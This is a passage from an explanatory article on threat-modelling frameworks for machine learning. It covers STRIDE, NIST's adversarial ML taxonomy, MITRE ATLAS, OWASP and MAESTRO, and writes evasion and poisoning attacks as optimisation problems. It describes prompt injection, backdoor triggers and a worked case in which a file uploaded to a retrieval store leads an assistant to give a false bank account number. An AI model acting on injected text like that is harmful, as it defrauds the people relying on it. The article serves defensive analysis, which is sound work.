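# Threat modelling frameworks for machine learning systems and their levels of abstraction

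## What a threat model is and how frameworks differ in abstraction

A threat model is a structured account of a system, its possible attackers, the ways they could succeed and the planned responses. Engineers write one to find flaws while they are still easy to fix. The practice was developed for ordinary software, much of it at Microsoft between about 1999 and 2012, and has since spread to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

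Several bodies now publish frameworks for machine learning systems. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and capabilities. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps that attackers take. OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, ranks the ways applications fail. The three overlap a great deal, but an entry in one often has no exact counterpart in another because they describe different kinds of things.

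### Four questions

A common starting point is the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners. They define threat modeling as analyzing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy, and they reduce it to four questions. One of the fifteen, Shostack (2024), explained why the questions are worded as they are in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

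The first question is "What are we working on?", and a team can answer it with any picture that its members agree on. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" brings in everything that the team finished long ago and can no longer change easily. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately broad so that people can answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" A team may reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack's colleagues added "enough" to his version for organisations new to the practice, but he thinks the addition has a drawback, since it is hard to say what good enough would be in the long run.

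An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine matches each question with frameworks for AI. It matches the first with MAESTRO, which divides an AI system into layers; the second with ATLAS and the OWASP lists; the third with AIDEFEND, a collection of defences; and the fourth with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a governance document separate from NIST's classification of attacks. The matches are approximate, since OWASP also recommends remedies. The second question, "What can go wrong?", has the most frameworks, because NIST's classification of attacks belongs there too. ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's classification give different kinds of answers to it.

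### Terms from computer security

An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would hurt somebody, such as customer records, the model itself, or money that a program can spend. An adversary is a person or group who might attack it, and a capability is something the adversary can do or control. For generative systems, which produce content such as text and images, NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025) lists four capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, or outside resources that the model will read (such as web pages), or may have only query access, the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. Saying that a model is vulnerable means little without specifying the capability an attacker needs, because a flaw that can be exploited only by people who can alter the training data is a different problem from one that any visitor to a website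 can exploit.

A trust boundary is a place in a system, such as a bank's login page, where data or control passes between parties whom the designer trusts to different degrees. Machine learning puts these boundaries in less familiar places. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, told engineers at Microsoft to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its provider. In their example, a company trains models on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and alters the data, and the company trains on the altered data although nobody has touched its servers.

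Security engineers sort harms by three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. MITRE's (2020) design document for ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, gives the example of an attacker violating integrity by changing a bank balance in a database. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. NIST keeps all three but calls the first "privacy". For generative systems it adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The original three fit misuse poorly because the attacker may be an ordinary user and the victim may have no connection to the system.

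### The parts of a machine learning system

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, divide an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment.

Developers may train a spam filter on labelled emails. They train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, on text from a great many websites, most of whose owners they do not know. The training program uses the data to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The resulting model is a large file of numbers, with code to run it. Language models are usually pre-trained on broad text data and then fine-tuned on smaller datasets that teach a task or a way of behaving. Different organisations often carry out different stages, so a company may build on a model whose training data it has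 never seen.

In operation, inputs reach the model through an inference interface, typically a network service that takes an input and returns a label, a score or text. The developer builds an application around this interface. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input) and passes the output to a screen, a database or another program. Many applications also have a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the passages that best match a question and places them next to it, so that the model can answer from material it never saw in training. Some applications also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model's output selects a tool, the application runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. An AI model that takes actions through tools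 over several steps is an agent. Kiribuchi and colleagues also draw a path from operation back to training, since records of use can become data for the next round of fine-tuning.

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question, retrieved passages and tool results together. NIST traces many weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, but an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the language-model version results from a desired feature and is unlikely to be fixed completely.

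Five attacks are common in this literature. In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a model in use so that it gives a wrong output, as when researchers made a classifier misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. In poisoning, which usually happens earlier, the attacker changes the training data or the model itself so that the model misbehaves, either in general or only when a chosen trigger appears. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to learn about the model's parameters or to build a copy that performs about as well. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is harmful in itself if the data set is, say, a list of loan defaults. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model act against the intentions of the application's developer.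 The user may type it, or it may be in a web page or document that the model will read. In this indirect form, the user is often the victim.

### What "level of abstraction" means

MITRE uses "level of abstraction" to mean how detailed a model is. It classes Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into broad phases, and Microsoft's STRIDE, which lists six types of threat, as high-level models. It classes databases of individual software exploits as low-level. MITRE's own ATT&CK is in the middle, detailed enough to connect an attacker's action with a defence against it.

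That single scale works less well for machine learning. A formula for the smallest change to an image that will make a classifier err defines the change exactly but leaves out how the attacker gets the image in front of the camera. An incident report may describe that step in full and leave out the change, so neither is a summary of the other. For AI frameworks, it is more useful to define a level of abstraction by the framework's basic unit: a component, a mathematical objective, an adversary action or an application failure.

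| Level | Unit of description | Question answered | Evidence required for an entry | Usual reader | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System description | A component, data flow or trust boundary | What does the system consist of, and where does trust change? | The design itself: diagrams, code, the builders' knowledge | Architects and developers | A diagram and a list of threats to its parts |
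| Mathematical objective | A goal for the attacker, with limits on access, knowledge and permitted changes | What is the attacker trying to achieve, and under what limits? | A published attack or proof | Machine learning researchers | A success rate, or a bound on one |
| Adversary sequence | A tactic (the immediate purpose) or a technique (the method) | What does the attacker do, and to what end? | Reports of incidents, or demonstrations by security researchers | Threat analysts, incident responders, testers who play the attacker | A chain of techniques, with possible defences |
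| Application failure | A failure mode, such as holding more permissions than necessary | What goes wrong in the application, whatever the cause? | Practitioners' judgement and, in the 2026 list, incident data | Developers, data scientists, security staff | A ranked list with examples and remedies |

STRIDE belongs in the first row, NIST's taxonomy in the second, ATLAS in the third and the OWASP lists in the fourth. NIST's taxonomy is written in words, but it fits in the second row because it describes the goals, capabilities and knowledge that a formula needs. *MCP-38*, a taxonomy of threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), uses a different division, with a table whose units are component, agent, system and governance.

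The differences in evidence probably matter most in practice. MITRE bases ATT&CK largely on public incident reports, with some additions from offensive research, and ATLAS follows the same method. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes ATLAS's reliance on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios as a limitation. MITRE defends this approach for ATT&CK because it excludes theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use, but concedes that the vast majority of incidents never become public. NIST draws on the research literature, where many evasion attacks have succeeded only in research settings.

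OWASP has relied on the judgement of practitioners, who can rank a threat highly before many incidents have been recorded. They put prompt injection first again in the August 2026 edition, although recorded cases are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm that backs the project, called this the first edition to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He added that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency, in which an application has more power to act than it needs. A threat can therefore be missing from a catalogue, or ranked low in it, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

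Entries at one of the four levels do not always break down neatly into entries at the level below. *From Models to Services* (2026), a study of models that providers offer as a network service, matches one of its threat groups to three OWASP entries: prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their single category of prompt injection to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS. In *MCP-38* (2026), the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after the user has come to rely on it, falls into several of OWASP's categories for agents but matches none precisely. This makes those categories less useful to an engineer who has to fix the problem. Such mismatches are consistent with the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which warns that searching for a perfect representation spoils threat modelling and advises making several.

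### One document at four levels

Suppose that a company's assistant answers employees' questions from a retrieval store, and that outside suppliers can upload files to the store. Somebody uploads a file whose text leads the assistant to give a false bank account number for a supplier. One sentence at each level describes it:

- System description: text from suppliers crosses a trust boundary into the store and reaches the model alongside the developer's instructions, with no check in between.
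- Mathematical objective: the attacker seeks a document d, of at most L words, that maximises the average, over a set Q of likely questions q, of the probability that the answer M(q, R(q, S ∪ {d})) contains the false number, where S is the store, R returns the best-matching passages and M is the model.
- Adversary sequence: the attacker learns that suppliers' files feed the assistant, writes a file that resembles employees' questions about payments, uploads it, and waits for somebody to pay the false account.
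- Application failure: the assistant presents an account number from a file that any supplier could have uploaded as though the company had confirmed it.

The formula shows that the attack has two requirements, which is easy to miss in the other three. R must select the document from the whole store, and M must then act on it. The attack fails if the search never returns the file, however many instructions it contains, or if the file matches the search perfectly but doesn't sway the answer. One file can be enough, since NIST cites work in which researchers crafted a single document that induced several kinds of bad behaviour. However, the formula has no term for the upload page, which may be the easiest place to intervene.

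Each description leads to a different remedy. An engineer using the system description might keep suppliers' files in a separate store. One using the objective might measure how often the attack succeeds before and after a change to the search, and one using the sequence might set an alert for uploads that contain payment details. The application failure suggests a rule that account numbers come only from the company's own register. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, which would still hold if the attacker found another way to reach the model.

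The attack is hard to classify. ATLAS has a technique called RAG Poisoning, yet the attacker has altered neither the training data nor the model's parameters. NIST classifies the poisoning of a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads at the time of use, and Kiribuchi and colleagues also group ATLAS's technique with prompt injection. The 2026 OWASP categories, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, include prompt injection, data and model poisoning, misinformation, and vector and embedding weaknesses, and an analyst could defend choosing more than one of them. The choice matters because a team that took the word "poisoning" literally might spend a week inspecting the training data and find nothing wrong.

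## Describing the system with data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows where data enters a system, what happens to it and where it goes next. Security engineers usually draw one before they discuss attacks, because they cannot judge what an attacker could change until they know what the system takes in and from whom. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a practitioner's walk-through, first diagrams a small image classifier called Husky AI, then uses the diagram to find attacks to try later.

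Engineers then check the diagram against a list of threats. The best-known list is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised for ordinary software. Several threat modelling methods for machine learning extend it.

### Drawing the diagram

The diagram has four kinds of element. A process, usually drawn as a circle, does something to data. A data store, drawn as a pair of parallel lines, holds it. An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is a person or service outside the team's control. A data flow is an arrow between any of these. Trust boundaries are dashed lines across the arrows.

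In a data flow diagram of a company's spam filter, outside senders are an external entity, and their emails flow to a classifier, which is a process. The classifier reads its model from a file, which is a data store. Employees, a second external entity, can mark a message as spam or harmless, and the marked messages go into another store. Every week a training process reads that store and writes a new model file. One trust boundary separates the company from the internet, and another separates the employees' marks from the training data, since a mark may be careless or come from a stolen account. The diagram shows that an outsider can reach the model in two ways. The classifier reads the outsider's email when it arrives, and the training process may read the same email in its next weekly run if an employee has marked it.

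Placing trust boundaries requires judgement. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a case study of a healthcare system, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) place them according to what a potential attacker could access. They examine every flow that crosses a boundary and the elements at both ends, and treat elements that have no contact across a boundary as secure. If a team forgets to draw a boundary, it can therefore exclude a threat from the analysis without considering it.

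The choice of symbol matters as well. In the version of STRIDE that goes through the diagram element by element, which Jaal and Bahsi take from a 2014 book by Shostack, each kind of element has its own threats:

- External entity: spoofing and repudiation.
- Data flow: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.
- Data store: tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service.
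- Process: all six, which adds elevation of privilege.

An earlier study of mobile health systems drew the AI model as an external entity. Jaal and Bahsi point out that, with the model drawn this way, the method does not cover tampering with the model or theft of its contents. A shorter version of the method, for large systems, covers only the data flows that cross trust boundaries.

A team also has to decide who or what it is trying to protect. Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates threats to a machine learning system, such as model theft, from threats that the system poses to others, because people use the phrase "threat modeling machine learning" for both.

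### How well STRIDE fits machine learning attacks

Each of the six threats violates a security property. The pairs below follow *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022).

| Threat | Property violated | What the attacker does | Instance in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Takes on somebody else's identity | An attacker poses as a trusted data source and sends false training data |
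| Tampering | Integrity | Changes data or code | An attacker flips the labels on some training examples |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies an action or deletes the record of it | A clinic denies that its model recommended a treatment, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Learns something secret | A user works out from a model's answers that a certain patient's record was in the training data |
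| Denial of service | Availability | Blocks or exhausts a resource | A flood of queries delays predictions that doctors are waiting for |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gains rights that nobody granted | Text in an email leads an agent to open files that the sender has no right to read |

*Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, an article by the security vendor Sophos, applies STRIDE to the infrastructure, interface and model of an AI system, and recommends it for new threats because it is a classic. However, people often claim that STRIDE does not work for AI. *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026), from another security vendor, SecureFlag, argues that conventional methods assume engineers can trace data through code that behaves consistently, and that AI breaks this assumption.

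SecureFlag's objection is strongest for agents, because the model's output determines at run time which tool the application calls. But a team can still draw every call that the application's code permits, so the method still works, though the diagram becomes more crowded and the list of threats longer.

A better test is to take known attacks and see where they go. Poisoning causes little trouble when the attacker has broken in: somebody who changes labels in the spam filter's training store has tampered with it. Membership inference goes under information disclosure, although Marshall and colleagues, in their guidance for Microsoft, call it a privacy issue and not a security one because the attacker never obtains the training data itself. Mauri and Damiani have a definition of confidentiality that covers it. Let F be a model trained on a data set f, and let F′ be a model trained on the same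 set after a random entry r has replaced one entry e:

f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if, for every entry e, someone observing F can infer the same things about e as someone observing F′. Membership inference works only when this condition fails. Nearest-neighbour classification labels a new item by looking up the most similar training example, so the training examples are part of the model and the condition fails completely.

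Evasion fits STRIDE much less well. A spammer might add harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. The spammer has impersonated nobody and changed nothing in transit, and anyone may send the company an email. Marshall and colleagues concede that the result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege). Yet they give elevation of privilege as the traditional parallel for targeted misclassification, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model, and a temporary denial of service as the parallel for random misclassification. Jaal and Bahsi put evasion under tampering. Mauri and Damiani list it among the attacks on deployed models, an asset to which they assign all six threats. An engineer who has already thought of evasion can find a place for it in STRIDE, but these disagreements suggest that the engineer would not have thought of it by working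 through the list.

The reason seems to be that STRIDE mixes two kinds of category. Information disclosure and denial of service are results, so they cover any attack that causes them. Spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege are acts that break a rule. Evasion produces a wrong answer without breaking a rule, and STRIDE has no category for wrong answers. Mauri and Damiani come close to adding one by redefining availability to mean that a model computes "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise", but the output of a classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is also distinguishable from noise.

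Some poisoning attacks also use only permitted input. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from raw Twitter posts and ended up producing racist and sexist ones. People could influence it by posting on Twitter, without breaking into a data store. STRIDE works for machine learning attacks that break an access rule, leak information or stop a service, but it is weak where permitted input produces a wrong result. A team can make up for much of this weakness by asking, for each process that trains or runs a model, what somebody could make it get wrong using only inputs they are allowed to send.

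### Adapting the method

Microsoft's guidance mainly changes how far the diagram extends. A reviewer of ordinary software might draw a data supplier as a rectangle at the edge and stop there. Marshall and colleagues assume the supplier is already compromised, so they include the training data stores and the machines that host them. They ask who can contribute to the data and whether the supplier could and would report a break-in. They also ask whether the team could find out when a bad entry arrived, isolate it and return to an earlier model. Answering these questions replaces one arrow marked "training data" with a chain of several parties. They treat ready-made models the same way, because a company that adapts a public model inherits any tampering with it.

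The guidance then lists eleven threats, most of them with a traditional parallel, a severity and possible defences. The last is an attack on the ordinary software underneath the model, which Marshall and colleagues consider easier than attacking the learning itself. The list dates from 2019 and does not include prompt injection.

McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning provide a generic diagram that a team can adapt. It has nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. They list 78 risks, ten for the system as a whole and the rest for individual components. For example, the inference algorithm's confidence scores can show an attacker whether a change to an input is working. Some of the risks involve no attacker. Their top ten includes overfitting, in which a model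 memorises its training data instead of learning from it. McGraw has argued in a talk that a security risk does not always need an attacker.

They also sort attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and by whether the target is the training data, the input or the model. This gives six types. Evasion is clearly manipulation of the input, whether or not the attacker had permission, because the scheme depends only on where the attacker acts and with what effect. The scheme also separates evasion from poisoning in systems that keep learning during use, where the same message may be both an input and a training example. An attack is evasion if it changes how the system treats that message, and poisoning if it changes how the system treats later ones.

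Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday*, a column reviewing published threat models, welcomed the Berryville analysis but found its list of risks hard to use. The list mixes things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and consequences, and its entries for data confidentiality and data storage overlap. The analysis goes through the components but not the data flows between them, and it covers tampering with data in transit mainly in one general entry among the system-wide risks. The reviewer concluded that it was more an analysis than a tool for making one, though somebody could build its core into a tool. IriusRisk, a threat modelling company, later did so, according to Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning*. In January 2024 the Berryville institute published a version of the analysis for large language models.

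STRIDE-AI, the method of Mauri and Damiani, takes longer to reach the six threats. It begins with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. The team lists its information assets, from the written requirements to the deployed model, and notes what each is for, which other assets it depends on and how it could fail. The team then matches each failure with a security property, and so with a threat. For example, labelled data fails when somebody deletes enough examples, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels. These failures violate authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. The procedure also identifies assets that a quick sketch would miss, such as the validation data that developers use to decide when to stop training. Changing a single item in that data may end the training too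 early.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Logger cards collect readings from sensors and sign them. The energy company's platform adds labels and sends the labelled data to a separate machine learning platform. An attacker could corrupt the training data by adding false readings or flipping the labels on real ones. The signatures protect against false readings, so the analyst can rule out that attack. They don't protect the labels, because the company adds those after the cards sign the readings. A list of assets and defences could easily hide this weakness, since the weakness depends on the order of the steps.

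Mauri and Damiani then ranked three threats with DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing of the training data scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the trained model 5.2. The order deserves little weight, since adding two points to one of the spoofing ratings would bring spoofing level with data tampering. They also warn that DREAD gives inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective.

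Analysing every asset takes time and access. To save time, *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes diagram symbols for AI assets that software links to a searchable collection of known threats, so that drawing the system also produces a list of threats. Access is harder to provide. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) argue in *ADMIn* that STRIDE-AI may suit the developers of AI software better than the organisations that buy it. They start from published attacks on data, models and inputs, and match these to the steps of a standard development process, from which users delete any step that doesn't apply. This probably makes threat modelling easier to begin, but a buyer who cannot inspect the vendor's training data still cannot tell which attacks on that data are realistic.

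For agents, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in 2025. Its seven layers are:

1. Foundation models.
2. Data operations, including retrieval stores.
3. Agent frameworks, the software that connects models to tools.
4. Deployment and infrastructure.
5. Evaluation and observability.
6. Security and compliance, which runs through all the others.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and with one another.

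The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that pass from one layer to another, as when a poisoned document in the data layer leads an agent to misuse a tool. The layers help teams remember where to look, particularly teams that think only about the model, but they don't replace trust boundaries. A retrieval store may hold the company's own manuals and files from strangers in the same layer, so the team still has to mark on the diagram who can write to the store.

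### A healthcare system

Jaal and Bahsi used STRIDE without new categories to test whether one diagram could reveal both conventional and machine learning threats. In their system, sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A smartphone app passes the readings to a central healthcare system, which queries a model and gives the predictions to medical staff and patients. The full diagram has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores and 25 flows. The study concentrates on the machine learning part, which consists of four processes (data engineering, model training, model tuning and performance monitoring), one store (the model registry) and nine flows.

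They drew six trust boundaries, three of them around machine learning assets. They examined the flow of labelled data from data engineering to training because it crosses a boundary. They reasoned that different teams may handle the two steps and that an attacker trying to poison the data would be interested in the labels. Training and tuning are inside the same boundary, so they left out the flow of the model between them, assuming that the organisation's procedures would protect it.

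Six of the nine flows cross a boundary. With the threats that STRIDE assigns to each kind of element, the number of combinations to consider is

6 flows × 3 + 1 store × 4 + 4 processes × 6 = 46.

Jaal and Bahsi report 18 threats: ten to flows, three to the store and five to the processes. Eight are attacks specific to machine learning and ten are conventional. Some of the 46 combinations yield no plausible attack, and some of the reported threats cover several elements, so the difference between 46 and 18 does not mean that they missed 28 threats. But they print only a selection of the 18, which includes no case of repudiation, and a reader cannot check why the other combinations were left out.

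The clearest benefit of the joint analysis is showing how one kind of attack can lead to another. An attacker who eavesdrops on queries to the model steals patient data, which is a conventional threat. The attacker can also use the queries and predictions to train a copy of the model, then search the copy for inputs that will fool the original. Encrypting this data flow would therefore protect privacy and make evasion harder.

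Two of the drawing decisions are more doubtful. Jaal and Bahsi classify evasion as tampering with the query on its way to the model. This covers an attacker who intercepts the query, but not a patient who deceives the sensor, because then the query arrives exactly as the central system sent it. They also draw the model registry as a data store, reasoning that it only responds to requests, as a database does. But in their diagram the registry returns predictions, and something must run the model to produce them. Drawing whatever runs the model as a separate process would have added spoofing and elevation of privilege to the list of threats.

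To check the results, Jaal and Bahsi surveyed four experts from their own professional networks. All four found the diagram sensible and the threats relevant, and they suggested additions, including insiders, privilege escalation and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these are not specific to machine learning but agreed that some might deserve another look. Insiders matter because the unexamined flow between training and tuning is safe only if the people inside that boundary are honest. The survey is weak evidence that the list of threats is complete, because experts can confirm that the listed threats are relevant but nobody has a full list to compare them with. The study also covers only models that an organisation develops itself, and it does not rank the threats or propose defences.

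### What an attacker can reach

The diagram can still provide something that the other levels of description need, which is a list of what each possible attacker can change and observe. For the healthcare system, it would look roughly like this:

| Attacker's position | Can change | Can observe | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient | Their own sensor readings | Predictions about themselves | Evasion, and poisoning on a small scale |
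| Somebody on the network between the central system and the registry | Queries and predictions in transit | The same traffic | Evasion, theft of patient data |
| Somebody inside data engineering | Training examples and their labels, and the data for checking performance | Patients' raw data | Poisoning that the checks may fail to reveal |
| Somebody with access to the registry | The deployed model | The model's parameters | Replacement or theft of the model |

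Following the arrows shows risks that are not obvious from a list of attacks. A patient's readings go to the model as a query and to data engineering as raw training data, so a false reading can affect that patient's prediction now and other patients' predictions later. Data engineering also supplies the labelled reference data for performance monitoring. An attacker there could corrupt both the model and the monitoring that should detect the damage, which is a good reason to obtain the reference data separately.

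McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and the table is a starting point for that estimate. One patient among many thousands controls very little of the data, while someone in data engineering may control all of it. How much a patient would have to alter a reading to change the prediction is a separate question, which depends on the model and requires a formal limit on the size of the change.

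## Attacks stated as mathematical objectives

Researchers write an attack as an optimisation problem to find out, for example, how far a patient would have to alter a sensor reading to change a prediction. The attacker chooses something, such as a change to an image, a set of training documents or a series of queries, to maximise or minimise a quantity within stated limits. These limits are the attacker's budget, and a defender may learn nothing about one budget from a result that holds under another.

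### NIST's classification

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, organise this research for NIST. They first separate predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative ones. Within each type, they classify attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

| | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
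| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (pre-training and fine-tuning) or deployment |
| Goal | Disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy | The same three, or enable misuse |
| Capability | Control of training data, the model, inputs in use or source code; query access; a limit on control over labels | Control of training data, the model or outside resources; query access |
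| Knowledge | White-box (full), grey-box (partial) or black-box (little or none) | The same |

The taxonomy counts the limit on labels as a capability, although it is a restriction. It describes attackers who can submit training examples but can't choose their labels. For instance, anyone can upload a file to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus software labels it. A backdoor attack usually needs two capabilities, control of the training data and control of the inputs to the deployed model, because the attacker has to train the model to respond to a trigger and later present that trigger.

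A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training process. Few outsiders know that much. A grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

The NIST taxonomy leaves out failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, and conventional attacks on the computers that run the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that it also lists some attacks more than once: model poisoning has three separate identifiers, and "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from different angles. They classify by technical method instead, which gives each attack one place and makes the list easier to search. The NIST taxonomy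 repeats attacks because the same method can serve several goals, and a defender who wants to detect an attack has to know which goal to measure. The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists no successor, though it records an error on the page where the index of attacks begins.

### From words to formulas

The categories in NIST's verbal taxonomy correspond fairly closely to parts of the formulas in the research behind it. The attacker's goal becomes the quantity they maximise or minimise. Their capability becomes the variable they choose and the set of permitted choices. Their knowledge determines what they can use to find a good choice, and the stage determines whether the developer trains the model before or after the attacker acts.

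A formula also needs numbers that a verbal description can leave unspecified. "Control of training data" could mean control of one document or half the data set. Two experiments in the same category of the taxonomy may give different results on whether an attack works because one let the attacker control a hundred times as much data.

### Evasion

In evasion, the attacker starts with an input x whose correct label is y and adds a change δ:

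maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

Here f is the model, L is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The developer trained the model to make the loss small, and the attacker tries to make it large. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead. Researchers sometimes state the problem differently and look for the smallest δ that changes the label.

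Δ usually contains every change up to some size. Size can mean the largest change to any single feature, the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, or the number of features that change. In research on images, the maximum size is usually small enough that a person would not notice the change. Other kinds of data have other limits. Altered text should keep its meaning, and altered network traffic must still be traffic that a computer could send. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies which found that methods from image research often violate these limits and produce inputs that could not exist.

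A small example shows how much depends on Δ. Suppose that an insurer scores claims on three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: the amount claimed (x₁), how long the customer has held the policy (x₂) and how late the customer reported the loss (x₃). The score is

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

and the insurer flags any claim that scores above 0. A fraudulent claim of (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the insurer flags it.

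Suppose first that the fraudster can move every feature by up to ε. The fraudster does best by lowering the amount, lengthening the policy and shortening the delay, each by ε. The score then falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε and reaches 0 when ε = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The altered claim is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 and passes.

Now suppose that the fraudster can change only the reporting delay. Cutting it to 0 lowers the score by 0.2 to 0.5, so the insurer still flags the claim. For the score to reach 0, the delay would have to be −1, which is off the scale. For the same model and claim, an analyst who lets all the features vary will report that a change of 0.2 defeats the model, while one who lets only the delay vary will report that no allowed change does. Both calculations are correct, but which one describes the insurer's risk depends on who can change which input,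 and that information has to come from the system diagram.

The best attack also depends on how the size of a change is measured. If the fraudster wants to change as few features as possible, lowering the amount by 0.35 is enough. If the aim is the shortest straight-line distance, the best altered claim has all three features at one third, about 0.31 from the original, compared with 0.35 for the claim that moves every feature by 0.2. But a fraudster probably cares about neither measure, since lowering x₁ means asking for less money. Someone who took over a long-standing customer's account could raise x₂ from 0.2 to 0.9, changing nothing else, and still claim the full amount. By the first measure this is the largest of the successful changes here, yet it may be the most attractive to a fraudster.

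The fraudster can find such changes without knowing the weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Inputs that fool a substitute model, as in the healthcare example, often fool the real one too, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection if anyone can query it.

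### Poisoning

Poisoning takes two levels to write down because the developer trains the model after the attacker has acted:

maximise A(θ*) over all sets P of at most k examples, where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples and θ denotes the model's parameters. On the lower level, the developer finds the parameters that minimize the loss on D and P combined. On the upper level, the attacker anticipates this training and chooses P to maximize the gain A. An exact solution is usually infeasible because checking each candidate P would require training another model. Attackers therefore use approximations, and measurements of how well these work may underestimate what the best P could do.

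Changing A gives the main kinds of poisoning in NIST's taxonomy. If A is the model's error on all inputs, the poisoning is an availability attack. If A is the error on a few chosen inputs, such as one customer's claims, the poisoning is targeted. For a backdoor, A is high when the model misbehaves on inputs that contain the trigger and behaves normally on the rest. A developer can usually detect an availability attack because the model's accuracy drops. Checking accuracy will probably miss a backdoor, because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger.

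The budget k in the formula can be a fixed count or a fixed share of the training data, in which case it grows with the data set. Research on pre-training has generally assumed a share, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look safe, because larger models train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents.

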